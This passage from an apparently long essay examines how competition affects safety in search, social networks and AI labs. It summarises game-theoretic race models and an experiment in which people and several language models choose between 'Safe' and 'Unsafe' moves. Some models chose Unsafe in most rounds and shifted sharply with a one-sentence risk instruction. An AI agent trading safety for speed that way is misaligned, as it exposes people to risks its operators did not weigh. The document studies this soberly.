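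The less safe practice gave no lasting advantage here because a better alternative earned more. But once Google had won, it had less reason to be careful. In 2013 the Commission's staff wrote to search companies again because the features that distinguish ads from ordinary results had become less noticeable.

### Which link failed, and whether chatbots share it

Neeva's case fits most of the chain. Advertising gave Google a large advantage, which grew as Google spent ad revenue on default placements. Neeva failed mainly because it could not offset that advantage. It had a decent product, experienced founders, investor funding and some customers willing to pay, but no affordable way to reach other potential customers. Its owners then withdrew it from the market instead of adding ads. Kagi's survival suggests that withdrawing was partly a choice.

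Chatbots differ from search in ways that should help a safer firm. Many people choose a chatbot by name and have tried more than one, so a new chatbot can probably get people to try it more easily than Neeva could. AI companies also seem to lose relatively little by refusing ads so far, as Anthropic's growth without them suggests.

That could change if people come to use whichever assistant is already on their phone or in their browser. Google would then have the same advantage it has in search, which is why Mehta extended his remedies to generative AI. The U.S. Department of Justice says AI products now threaten Google's dominance, but warns that this opportunity may disappear if Google can keep spending its monopoly profits on defaults.

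A small AI company can also do what Kagi and DuckDuckGo did and pay another firm for the part that is expensive to build. It could buy access to a model and offer it without ads, reminders or tracking, because those are choices about the product around the model. It can do much less if it thinks the supplier tests the model too little or has trained it to flatter users too much, unless it pays the cost of developing a frontier model of its own.

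## Social networks without advertising

A social network has a *direct network effect*, meaning that each user's benefit depends on who else uses it, so it has to win over groups of friends. Neeva could win people over one at a time, because a search engine works just as well for someone whose friends all use a different one.

Suppose a woman has 100 friends, all on a network that carries ads. The network itself is worth 10 to her and each friend on it adds 0.1, for a total of 20. A new network without ads is worth 13, plus the same 0.1 per friend. If she uses only one network and none of her friends has moved, moving would cut her benefit from 20 to 13. She gains by moving only if more than 35 of them have already moved. If her friends are all in the same position, nobody moves, although everyone would get 23 if they moved together.

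If a user will switch networks once 35 of her friends have, she doesn't need 35 per cent of the population to switch too. A new network can therefore start in a small group whose members mostly know each other, as Facebook did at Harvard in 2004. App.net and Ello instead attracted people who disliked advertising but were scattered.

### App.net

Dalton Caldwell launched App.net in 2012 as an alternative to Twitter that charged its users. Creative Bloq's *App.net proposes alternative to Twitter* quotes the company's pitch that a social network paid for by advertising is "inextricably at odds with the interests of users and developers". Caldwell asked the public for $500,000 in advance and got about $800,000 from roughly 12,000 people, most of whom paid $50 for a year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already invested in the company, and one of the firm's partners joined the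 board, as Weiss (2012) announced in *App.net is Not Vaporware*.

App.net soon cut its price to $36 a year. Tom's Hardware's *Would-Be Twitter Killer App.net To Shut Down In March* reports that the company added a free version in February 2013, then a notification service and a crowdfunding tool. It reportedly passed 100,000 accounts that year. But free users needed an invitation and could follow only 40 people, which limited the connections that make a social network worth joining.

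The first big round of renewals came due in spring 2014. Caldwell said enough people had renewed to cover hosting but not salaries, according to The Loop's *App.net lays off all employees, but service will continue* (2014). The company let everyone go, including the founders, and left the service running. Revenue kept falling, according to the closing statement in Pixel Envy's *App.net and Micro.blog*, and App.net shut down in March 2017.

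Ads would not have saved App.net at its size. Twitter's 2013 revenue was $665 million, or a little under $3 for each of its roughly 240 million monthly users. At that rate, 100,000 users would have brought App.net less than $300,000 a year. Its 12,000 original backers would have brought in about $430,000 if they had all renewed at $36.

Engadget's *App.net dies on March 14th, 2017* (2017) reports that Caldwell blamed a "chicken-and-egg issue". App.net wanted outside developers to build apps on its service. Plenty of them started, but the service had too few users to support their apps, and without good apps few new users came. This is an *indirect* network effect, in which users benefit from other users because those other users attract developers. The developer Marco Arment, in *App.net’s unrealized potential as an API* (2014), put more of the blame on the company for adding a paywall when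 it already faced that problem.

App.net failed mainly because it had too few users, but refusing ads contributed to that by leading the company to charge them. Ello also refused ads but did not charge its users.

### Ello

Ello was a free social network that opened to invited members in the summer of 2014. Its manifesto, which MetaFilter's *Ello?* (2024) reproduces, told users of other networks, "You are the product that's bought and sold." In late September, people began leaving Facebook for Ello because Facebook was making drag performers use their legal names.

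*Ello is the doomed utopia we can't stop building* reports that requests to join rose from 4,000 an hour on a Thursday to 40,000 an hour on Friday, and stayed there until Monday. Three days at that rate comes to nearly 3 million requests. A month later, Ello claimed about a million members, with millions more waiting. A waiting list is worse for a social network than for most products because it separates friends who wanted to join together.

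Ello had started with about $435,000 of venture capital. In October 2014 it raised another $5.5 million and became a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose charter commits it to a social purpose as well as profit. The charter banned it from selling ads or users' data and required any buyer to accept the same terms. Ello planned to sell optional features instead, but it doesn't seem to have published its revenue. It gradually turned into a showcase for artists, who could compete for paid commissions from brands. Talenthouse, which ran similar contests, bought Ello and later ran into financial trouble. Ello went offline in the summer of 2023.

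The writer Andy Baio, whom Reece (2024) quotes, had worried that outside funding aligned Ello's values with its investors instead of its community. Stratechery's *Ello and Consumer-Friendly Business Models* had predicted within days of the rush that Ello would fail because of its business model, which it called hostile to consumers.

Ello did run out of money, but only after nine years, and its charter could forbid an owner to sell ads without obliging one to keep the site running. It had lost its chance to become a general social network long before that, when it was free to use and had millions of dollars in the bank. The most likely reason it kept so little of the early rush of interest is that users' friends weren't on it, though in its first weeks it also lacked basic features, such as a way to block other users.

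### Paying for everyone to leave

If people stay on a network because their friends do, heavy use doesn't show that they are glad it exists. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured the difference among American college students in the summer of 2023. Their final sample had 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. Another 272 students answered the same questions about map apps.

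The researchers wanted to know how much they would have to pay each student to give up an app for four weeks. They asked whether the student would accept various amounts until they had narrowed the answer to a $20 range. A computer separately picked an offer. A student selected for the study would give up the app and receive the computer's offer if it was above the amount they had said they would accept. Otherwise, they would keep the app and get nothing. Exaggerating therefore couldn't raise the payment, but it could make a student miss a deal they would have liked.

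The researchers first asked students about leaving on their own. They then described a larger study in which all participants at the student's university would be asked to leave, and finally one in which all participants, including the student, would leave together. In the last case, students could also offer to pay.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
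| The user leaves after the others have been asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The drop from $55 to $39 is the ordinary network effect, since TikTok is worth less with fewer people on it. The sign changes in the last row because a user who quits alone loses the app and is also left out while everyone else uses it. If having TikTok around is worth −$24 to the average user and quitting alone would make them another $55 worse off, then being without it while everyone else has it is worth −$79. For Instagram the figure is −$53.

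Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which people choose to use a product they would prefer nobody had. Sixty per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users would have paid to have everyone leave. The average value of map apps stayed clearly positive, so the students weren't just expressing a dislike of technology companies.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who did not use the apps would pay even more to be rid of them. When the average includes these non-users, it rises to $43 for TikTok, which implies about $64 for each non-user. Part of the harm from a social network therefore falls on people who do not use it. A company can even profit by making life worse for non-users, for example by hiding comments from anyone without an account.

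The amounts are less certain than they look. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, against 57 per cent of those who agreed. The collective offer would take effect only if two-thirds of a university signed up, and Instagram users thought the chance of that was about 45 per cent. When asked whether they would prefer a world without TikTok, 33 per cent of its users said yes, far fewer than had offered to pay.

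The experiment also didn't test advertising. An Instagram without ads would leave non-users out in the same way. The results do explain how a dominant network can keep users it makes worse off, which gives it room to lower its quality.

### Facebook's promise of privacy

In *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook*, Dina Srinivasan (2019), a former digital advertising executive, argues that competition had kept Facebook's standards up and that they fell once it had beaten its rivals. Her argument differs from the usual account, in which competition pushes firms towards less safe practices.

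In 2006, about 100 million people used MySpace and 12 million used Facebook. Anyone could join MySpace, and by default anyone could see a member's profile. News reports blamed this openness for sexual assaults and suicides. Facebook at first required a university email address and showed profiles only to classmates and friends. Its privacy policy was about 950 words long and promised not to collect private information with *cookies*, small files that identify a browser. Within about two years, Facebook had overtaken MySpace.

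Facebook tested that promise several times. In November 2007 it launched Beacon, which let other websites announce on Facebook what a user had rented or bought. A security researcher soon found that the sites sent Facebook this information even when the user had clicked "No, Thanks", and a public outcry made Facebook retreat. In 2010 it began supplying Like buttons to other websites. Another researcher showed that the buttons sent Facebook data on which pages its users visited, even when they didn't click the button. Facebook said it did not use the information for advertising.

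At the time, Facebook let users vote on changes to its privacy rules. In late 2012 it proposed abolishing these votes, and 88 per cent of voters opposed this. But the result was binding only if 30 per cent of users, more than 300 million people, took part. About 589,000 did, and Facebook abolished the votes. In June 2014, as Google was closing Orkut, a rival network, Facebook announced that it would use people's activity on other websites to target ads.

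The timing fits Srinivasan's account, but it also fits other explanations. Facebook went public in 2012 and had new investors to satisfy. Twitter and Snapchat were still competing with it in 2014. Srinivasan also accepts that people preferred Facebook partly for its design and its use of real names, so it is hard to tell how many joined for the privacy.

American courts have not adopted this account. In a lawsuit on a similar theory, users argued that Facebook would have had to pay them $5 a month for their data if it had not been deceptive, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit By Users*. A judge rejected their expert's evidence as too speculative in September 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wins Summary Judgment in Facebook User Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025) reports, and the users have appealed. Two months later, in a separate case, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court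 for the District of Columbia ruled that Facebook's owner, Meta, has no monopoly. That ruling depended on whether Meta has a monopoly now, as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains, so it leaves open whether Meta had one in 2014.

If Srinivasan is right, Facebook won with the safer practice and then dropped it, so a safer practice can disappear without the safer firm failing or matching a rival. In the growth model with strong feedback, a safer firm with a large enough lead takes the market, but nothing in the model makes it stay safe afterwards.

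More competition would not necessarily have protected users either. Boasberg's opinion describes what happened after a strong rival, TikTok, arrived in the United States in 2018. TikTok chooses videos by predicting what each person will want to watch next, so it is entertaining even to someone with no friends there. Users began spending time on it instead of on Meta's apps, and Meta added Reels, a near copy, to keep them. Americans now spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. This is a case of matching, in which Meta matched TikTok's ability to hold attention. Competition seems to protect whatever users notice and will leave over, which in 2007 included privacy.

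### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon and Bluesky try to make it easier to leave. Each uses an *open protocol*, a published set of rules that anyone's software can use to exchange posts. Mastodon consists of thousands of separately run servers whose members can follow each other, much as people with different email providers can write to each other.

If the old and new networks exchanged posts through an open protocol, the woman with 100 friends could reach all of them from either. She would compare 20 with 23 and move at once. A server that introduced ads would have to be good enough in other ways to keep her.

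| | Mastodon | Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A non-profit | A public benefit corporation |
| Money | Roughly half a million euros in donations in 2023; server operators pay their own costs | $15 million from investors in October 2024, after a smaller round in 2023 |
| Size | Under a million monthly users in 2025, down from about 2.5 million in late 2022 | More than 40 million accounts by late 2025, most of them inactive on a given day |

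Mastodon's non-profit has no investors expecting a return, so it can survive a fall in use that would have shut Ello down. It also has little money to make the software easier to use or attract people. *The Quiet Death of Ello's Big Dreams* argues that a buyer can reverse the good intentions of a closed network but not those of an open one, and that open networks are hard to fund.

Like Ello, Bluesky has venture capital funding and a public benefit charter, but its users have more protection. They can move their posts and followers to another provider, which could keep running if Bluesky closed or filled up with ads. Most still depend on the company's servers, so this protection is largely untested.

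Neither protocol helps people reach friends who are still on X, formerly Twitter. Both networks have grown mainly in bursts, when many people had a reason to leave X at once. Mastodon surged after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and Bluesky surged when Brazil blocked X in 2024 and again after that year's American election.

An experiment supports the idea that other apps become more attractive when users leave a network together. In January 2025, when the United States was about to ban TikTok, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young TikTok users how much they would value another app if they alone left TikTok, and if everyone did. The share who would value Instagram more than before exceeded the share who would value it less by 14 percentage points if they left alone, and by 48 points if everyone left. For Snapchat, which people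 use mainly to message friends, the gap rose from around zero to 15 points.

Companies that sell ads can also use open protocols. Meta's Threads began exchanging posts with Mastodon servers in 2024 and had about 400 million monthly users a year later, several hundred times as many as Mastodon. People can use the protocol to leave Threads, but it gives them little reason to do so.

### Chatbots need fewer friends

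A chatbot is useful even to someone who knows nobody else who uses it, which makes it more like TikTok than the early Facebook. A safer company can therefore win customers one at a time. It doesn't need to attract their friends too, which was the main obstacle for App.net and Ello. Chatbots' network effects are mostly indirect, because developers prefer to build on the models with the most customers. Direct network effects could grow if people start sharing projects and group conversations with an assistant, or if one company's AI agents work best with each other.

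People who don't use chatbots may also feel pressure to start. A student might use one mainly because everyone else in the class does, and might prefer that nobody did. This pressure is a reason to use a chatbot, but not to choose the least safe one, so it enlarges the market without favouring any firm.

Costs, however, make it harder for an AI firm to survive than for a social network. App.net ran for almost three years with no employees because hosting short messages is cheap. A chatbot that stopped improving would fall behind within months. Open-weight models offer some of the protection of an open protocol, since people can keep running a model after its developer closes, but someone still has to pay to train the next one.

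Srinivasan's account applies to chatbots with little change. Users who stopped believing OpenAI's promises about ads in ChatGPT could switch to several rivals of similar quality, and most wouldn't lose contact with friends by switching. They would have less protection if those rivals no longer existed, or if the company broke a promise in a way they couldn't detect, as Facebook did for a few weeks with Beacon.

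## Models and experiments in which firms choose how safe to be

Meta added Reels to its apps because TikTok was taking up its users' time, long before TikTok could have put it out of business. Firms often react to a rival this early, and they may react even earlier if they expect the rival to cut corners. In the growth model described earlier, the two firms never change their practices, so safety declines only as the safer firm shrinks. But if firms choose how safe to be and take their rivals' likely choices into account, all of them can become less safe while their market shares stay the same.

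Economists study such choices with game theory. A model sets out who the players are, what each can choose and what each gets as a result. The usual prediction is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

### Two early models of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take. Precautions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the team less likely to finish first. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, because the other teams stop work once one succeeds (Polborn, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, 2025).

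An example with invented numbers shows the problem that the teams face. Two equally skilled teams can each be careful or hasty. A careful winner causes a catastrophe 5 per cent of the time and a hasty winner 20 per cent of the time. A hasty team beats a careful one four times out of five. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 100 to a team, losing without one is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. On average, a team then gets:

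| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 57 | 32 |
| Team is hasty | 68 | 48 |

Each team does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so both are hasty and each gets 48. Each would have got 57 if both had been careful. When both are hasty, the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent instead of 5, and neither team is more likely to win.

The result depends on how much the teams mind losing. If losing were worth 80 instead of 20, a team with a careful rival would get 86 by being careful and 79 by being hasty. Two careful teams would therefore stay careful, but two hasty teams would also stay hasty, so the outcome would depend on what each team expected the other to do.

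Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that hostility between teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that information about one another's abilities can too. For example, two teams that know they are equally capable have a strong reason to drop precautions to get ahead.

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled firms that don't look ahead but tend to copy whichever kind of firm earns more, much as Alchian described. Some firms are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start out safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. In each round, the firms divide a benefit in proportion to their speed, and the safe ones also pay for precautions. Later experiments set the benefit at 4, the cost of precautions at 1 and an unsafe firm's speed at 1.5 times a safe one's. Two safe firms then earn 1 each, and two unsafe firms earn 2 each.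 When a safe firm meets an unsafe one, the safe firm earns 0.6 and the unsafe firm earns 2.4. The leader at the end wins a large prize, but unsafe firms risk a setback.

In this model, firms that ignore safety come to dominate if the prize is easy to reach. Han and colleagues also found conditions in which society would benefit from more risk-taking, so always requiring caution could do harm. The model's main simplification is that firms react only to what has already happened and don't try to predict what their rivals will do next.

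### Whether more rivals make a race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of developing AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

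If more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger proportion on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI until their number passes a critical level, beyond which they expect to lose but race anyway.

In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm may as well try to win the race, because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it had taken part. Suppose ten equal firms are racing. There is a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe, which would cost every firm 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 200. Each firm in the race expects to lose 16. If one quits and the chance of a catastrophe falls to 29 per cent, it expects to lose 29. A firm's executives could therefore sincerely call for regulation while investing as fast as they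 can.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only a few AI companies.

These results depend on three assumptions: speed and safety compete for the same resources, being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe harms every firm.

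A year earlier, Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In his model, each player decides how much to restrict a new technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology more competitive, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The player with the fewest restrictions therefore sets the risk for all. Any other player can relax its restrictions to the same level without adding to the danger, so every player matches the most reckless one.

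Each player's chance of winning the prize depends on its relative strength, as in the Tullock contest described earlier. If a small lead in strength raises that chance enough, the players drop all restrictions, even if winning is worth very little compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe.

With *N* identical players, the pressure to relax restrictions is proportional to

(*N* − 1)*w* / (*N*(*N* + *w*)),

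where *w* is the value of winning divided by the cost of a catastrophe. If *w* is 0.5, this comes to 0.10 with two players, 0.07 with five and 0.04 with ten. A small change in strength rarely decides a contest among ten players, but a player that relaxes its restrictions still bears the whole increase in risk. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case. By the formula, that holds only if winning is worth less than a catastrophe would cost. If *w* is 5, the pressure is greatest with three or four players.

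The effect of adding rivals thus depends partly on where the danger comes from. If one careless company could cause a catastrophe alone, as in Polborn's model, each company has a strong reason not to be the most careless. If every company's work adds to the total danger, each controls only a fraction of it and gains less from holding back.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the danger adds up in this way. Three labs are developing AI during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

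A lab that goes more slowly has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe happens, each lab keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a commercial prize. The prize makes up half the industry's total value, and labs that arrive earlier are more likely to win it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level.

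Gan assumes, following the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a research group, that labs at full speed would need 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. He sets the value of a head start so that racing labs choose this speed. He then calculates that if one rule set the speed of all three labs to maximise their joint value, they would need 69 months and the chance of a catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

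The gap comes from how much extra safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers the total danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, which makes up for getting their money a month later. (Here "danger" means the monthly risks added together.) A racing lab demands

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly cost of waiting, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 points. It is three times the common-rule figure because a lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger. The second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 points, and reflects the better odds that the lab would give up. Together they come to about 8.3 points, 33 times what labs demand under a common rule.

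Gan also removes each cause separately:

| What the labs face | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Only the prize for speed: each lab counts all the danger it creates | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Only the shared danger: speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
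| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.) The prize for speed and labs' failure to count all the danger they create multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason to hurry. Removing the prize alone closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and a common rule, but it would close only the last 27 if each lab already counted all the danger it created.

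Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. Its share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. Below about 12 per cent, a prize is no longer necessary to explain an 18-month race in the model, because without one, impatience and the shared danger would make labs go even faster. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates aren't limited to a full-speed race, so Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher.

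The length of the race depends heavily on how much a head start is worth, which nobody has measured. If a head start were worth half as much, the race would last 29 months and the labs would have a 49 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The length also depends on the number of labs. Two labs would race for 28 months, while four would race for 15 and spend all the computing power they could on capability, leaving none for customers.

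The benefit of delay also depends on labs learning about safety as time passes. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow them. The 69-month path is therefore less promising if most safety lessons come from building more capable models. Under the common rule, labs would spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing power on capability, which is close to a pause. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be 47 per cent.

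### When one lab slows down alone

If one of Gan's three labs slows to the common-rule pace by itself, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is 27 per cent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With milder restraint, the proportion is only slightly higher. If one lab cuts its share to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three do, which is 30 per cent of the reduction.

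Putting these figures into Gan's payoff formula shows how the costs and benefits fall:

| Who slows to the common-rule pace | Expected value of the restrained lab, compared with racing | Expected value of each rival, compared with racing |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | About a fifth lower | More than twice as high |
| All three labs | More than three times as high | Not applicable |

When one lab commits to slowing down alone, the industry becomes safer, but the rewards go to its rivals. The lab's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 per cent. Its rivals share the chance it gave up and are also less likely to lose everything in a catastrophe.

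Rivals don't always slow down when one firm shows restraint. With three labs, Gan finds that a small act of restraint leads rivals to slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's business, and to speed up if it is worth less. In a more optimistic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will stay cautious, they should slow down too, and every firm can end up better off.

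In Gan's model, requiring every lab to do more safety work helps less than expected because the labs respond by racing harder. When the share of computing power required for safety rises from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less for customers. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. With a common rule on speed, the same share for safety would reduce it to 4 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, lets each company decide its own speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

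If every lab published its capability findings immediately, research would slow, because no lab could get ahead and each lab's work would bring all of them closer to the same dangers. The labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. But labs can keep some findings private or publish them late, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

### When competition raises spending on safety

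Competition has a more favourable effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, by Nikita Tsoy. A single AI company provides a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. Each business then negotiates a fee, decides whether to pay for extra safety training of its own, and chooses how much to sell. If the model gives a customer bad advice, only the business loses money, through fines or a damaged reputation.

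The competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Winning those customers benefits the business but not the industry as a whole.

Tsoy's formulas allow a numerical example. Suppose the businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), twice as much safety data halves the cost of accidents, and the businesses do their own extra training. The table compares how much safety data each business's model ends up with:

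| Competing businesses | Compared with a market of two | Compared with the level that maximises industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The same | 15% higher |
| 5 | 17% lower | 53% higher |
| 10 | 33% lower | Twice as high |

As the number of competitors grows, each business does less safety training, but the amount it does is further above the level that would suit the industry. With ten businesses, each sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents. If there are enough businesses, the provider's spending outweighs this decline and safety starts to rise again, because one improvement to the model then benefits many paying customers.

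The provider may still spend too little on safety. When it makes the model safer, every business benefits, but it recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. The businesses would be willing to pay jointly for a safer model, but each bargains alone. The provider invests more in safety if it charges a flat subscription than if it charges by usage.

Tsoy's businesses try to take customers from their rivals by being safer, because they pay for their own accidents, whereas Gan's labs try to do it by being faster. A travel agency that trains its chatbot better also keeps the benefit, while a lab that slows down bears the burden of protecting its rivals from catastrophe as well as itself.

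Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only errors that become steadily rarer with more training data, such as toxic replies. Because his main model has only one AI developer, the result doesn't show that competition among developers would make them more careful. The businesses spend "too much" only when judged by their profits, and the main analysis leaves harm to consumers from accidents out of its measure of welfare.

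The same company could invest heavily in some kinds of safety and neglect others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition will bring considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because such work is hard to separate from making a better product. But it also argues that leading AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that some have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Such a company's total safety spending could rise every year despite this neglect.

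### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The payments per round were the same as in Han's model above. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

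The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore faced a 30 per cent risk. Players who lost the race faced no risk of a setback.

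The rules give a player's average earnings, in points, for a race that lasts nine rounds:

| Choices over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always chooses Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

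Always choosing Unsafe is a very bad strategy when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. But a player who chooses it just once more than the rival wins the whole prize at little risk, so each player has a reason to be slightly less safe than the other.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they were not. The 10 per cent group was added later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

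The best predictor of a player's choice was what the rival had just done. The odds of choosing Unsafe after both players had chosen Safe were a little over half the odds after only the rival had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this pattern, which looks like players matching their rivals, by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed. They warn against reading it as proof that one player's choice caused the other's.

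The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move someone from choosing it 50 per cent of the time to 57 per cent. The effect was only just statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate points the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

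Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model with four kinds of player. One always chooses Safe, one always chooses Unsafe, and two copy their rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. The model reproduces the experiment's broad pattern only when players respond weakly to differences in earnings. In the version that fits best, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 points more adopts it 62 per cent of the time, which is only a little more often than by chance. When players respond strongly, the model predicts Unsafe choices about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time, from the lowest maximum risk to the highest, which is very different from what people did in the experiment.

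### Language models playing the race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe this often:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
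| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but people varied far more among themselves than most of the models did. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap between the players best predicted those of GPT-5-nano.

Pham and colleagues examined the effect of falling behind in races with three to five players, using two small OpenAI models. In some races, the instructions also described the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks. GPT-5-nano behaved as follows:

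| Description of the executive | Unsafe choices when leading | Unsafe choices when last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% |

Players that are behind choose Unsafe more often in the first two rows and less often in the last two. The reversal may occur because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward faster, so the leaders include many players that were already choosing it often. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices. With no description, it chose Unsafe 84 per cent of the time when leading and 87 per cent when last.

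The descriptions had a much larger effect. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points across the models tested. A company that put an AI agent in charge of such decisions could therefore greatly change the agent's behaviour with one sentence of instructions.

The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a new move only 22 per cent of the time and expected earnings only 17 per cent. They did not run this test on the seven models in the comparison, so it is unclear whether those models chose Unsafe for strategic reasons or responded to the wording.

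### From players to companies

Every race in both experiments had at least two players, so the experiments can't show that competition causes unsafe choices. People might have chosen Unsafe just as often with no rival, since it earned them more in each round. Testing this would require a group who played alone for the same prize.

An Unsafe choice could ruin only the person who made it. Rivals could at worst lose the race, and bystanders lost nothing. The experiment therefore left out both external harm and the shared catastrophe that is central to the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful if someone else would bear the losses.

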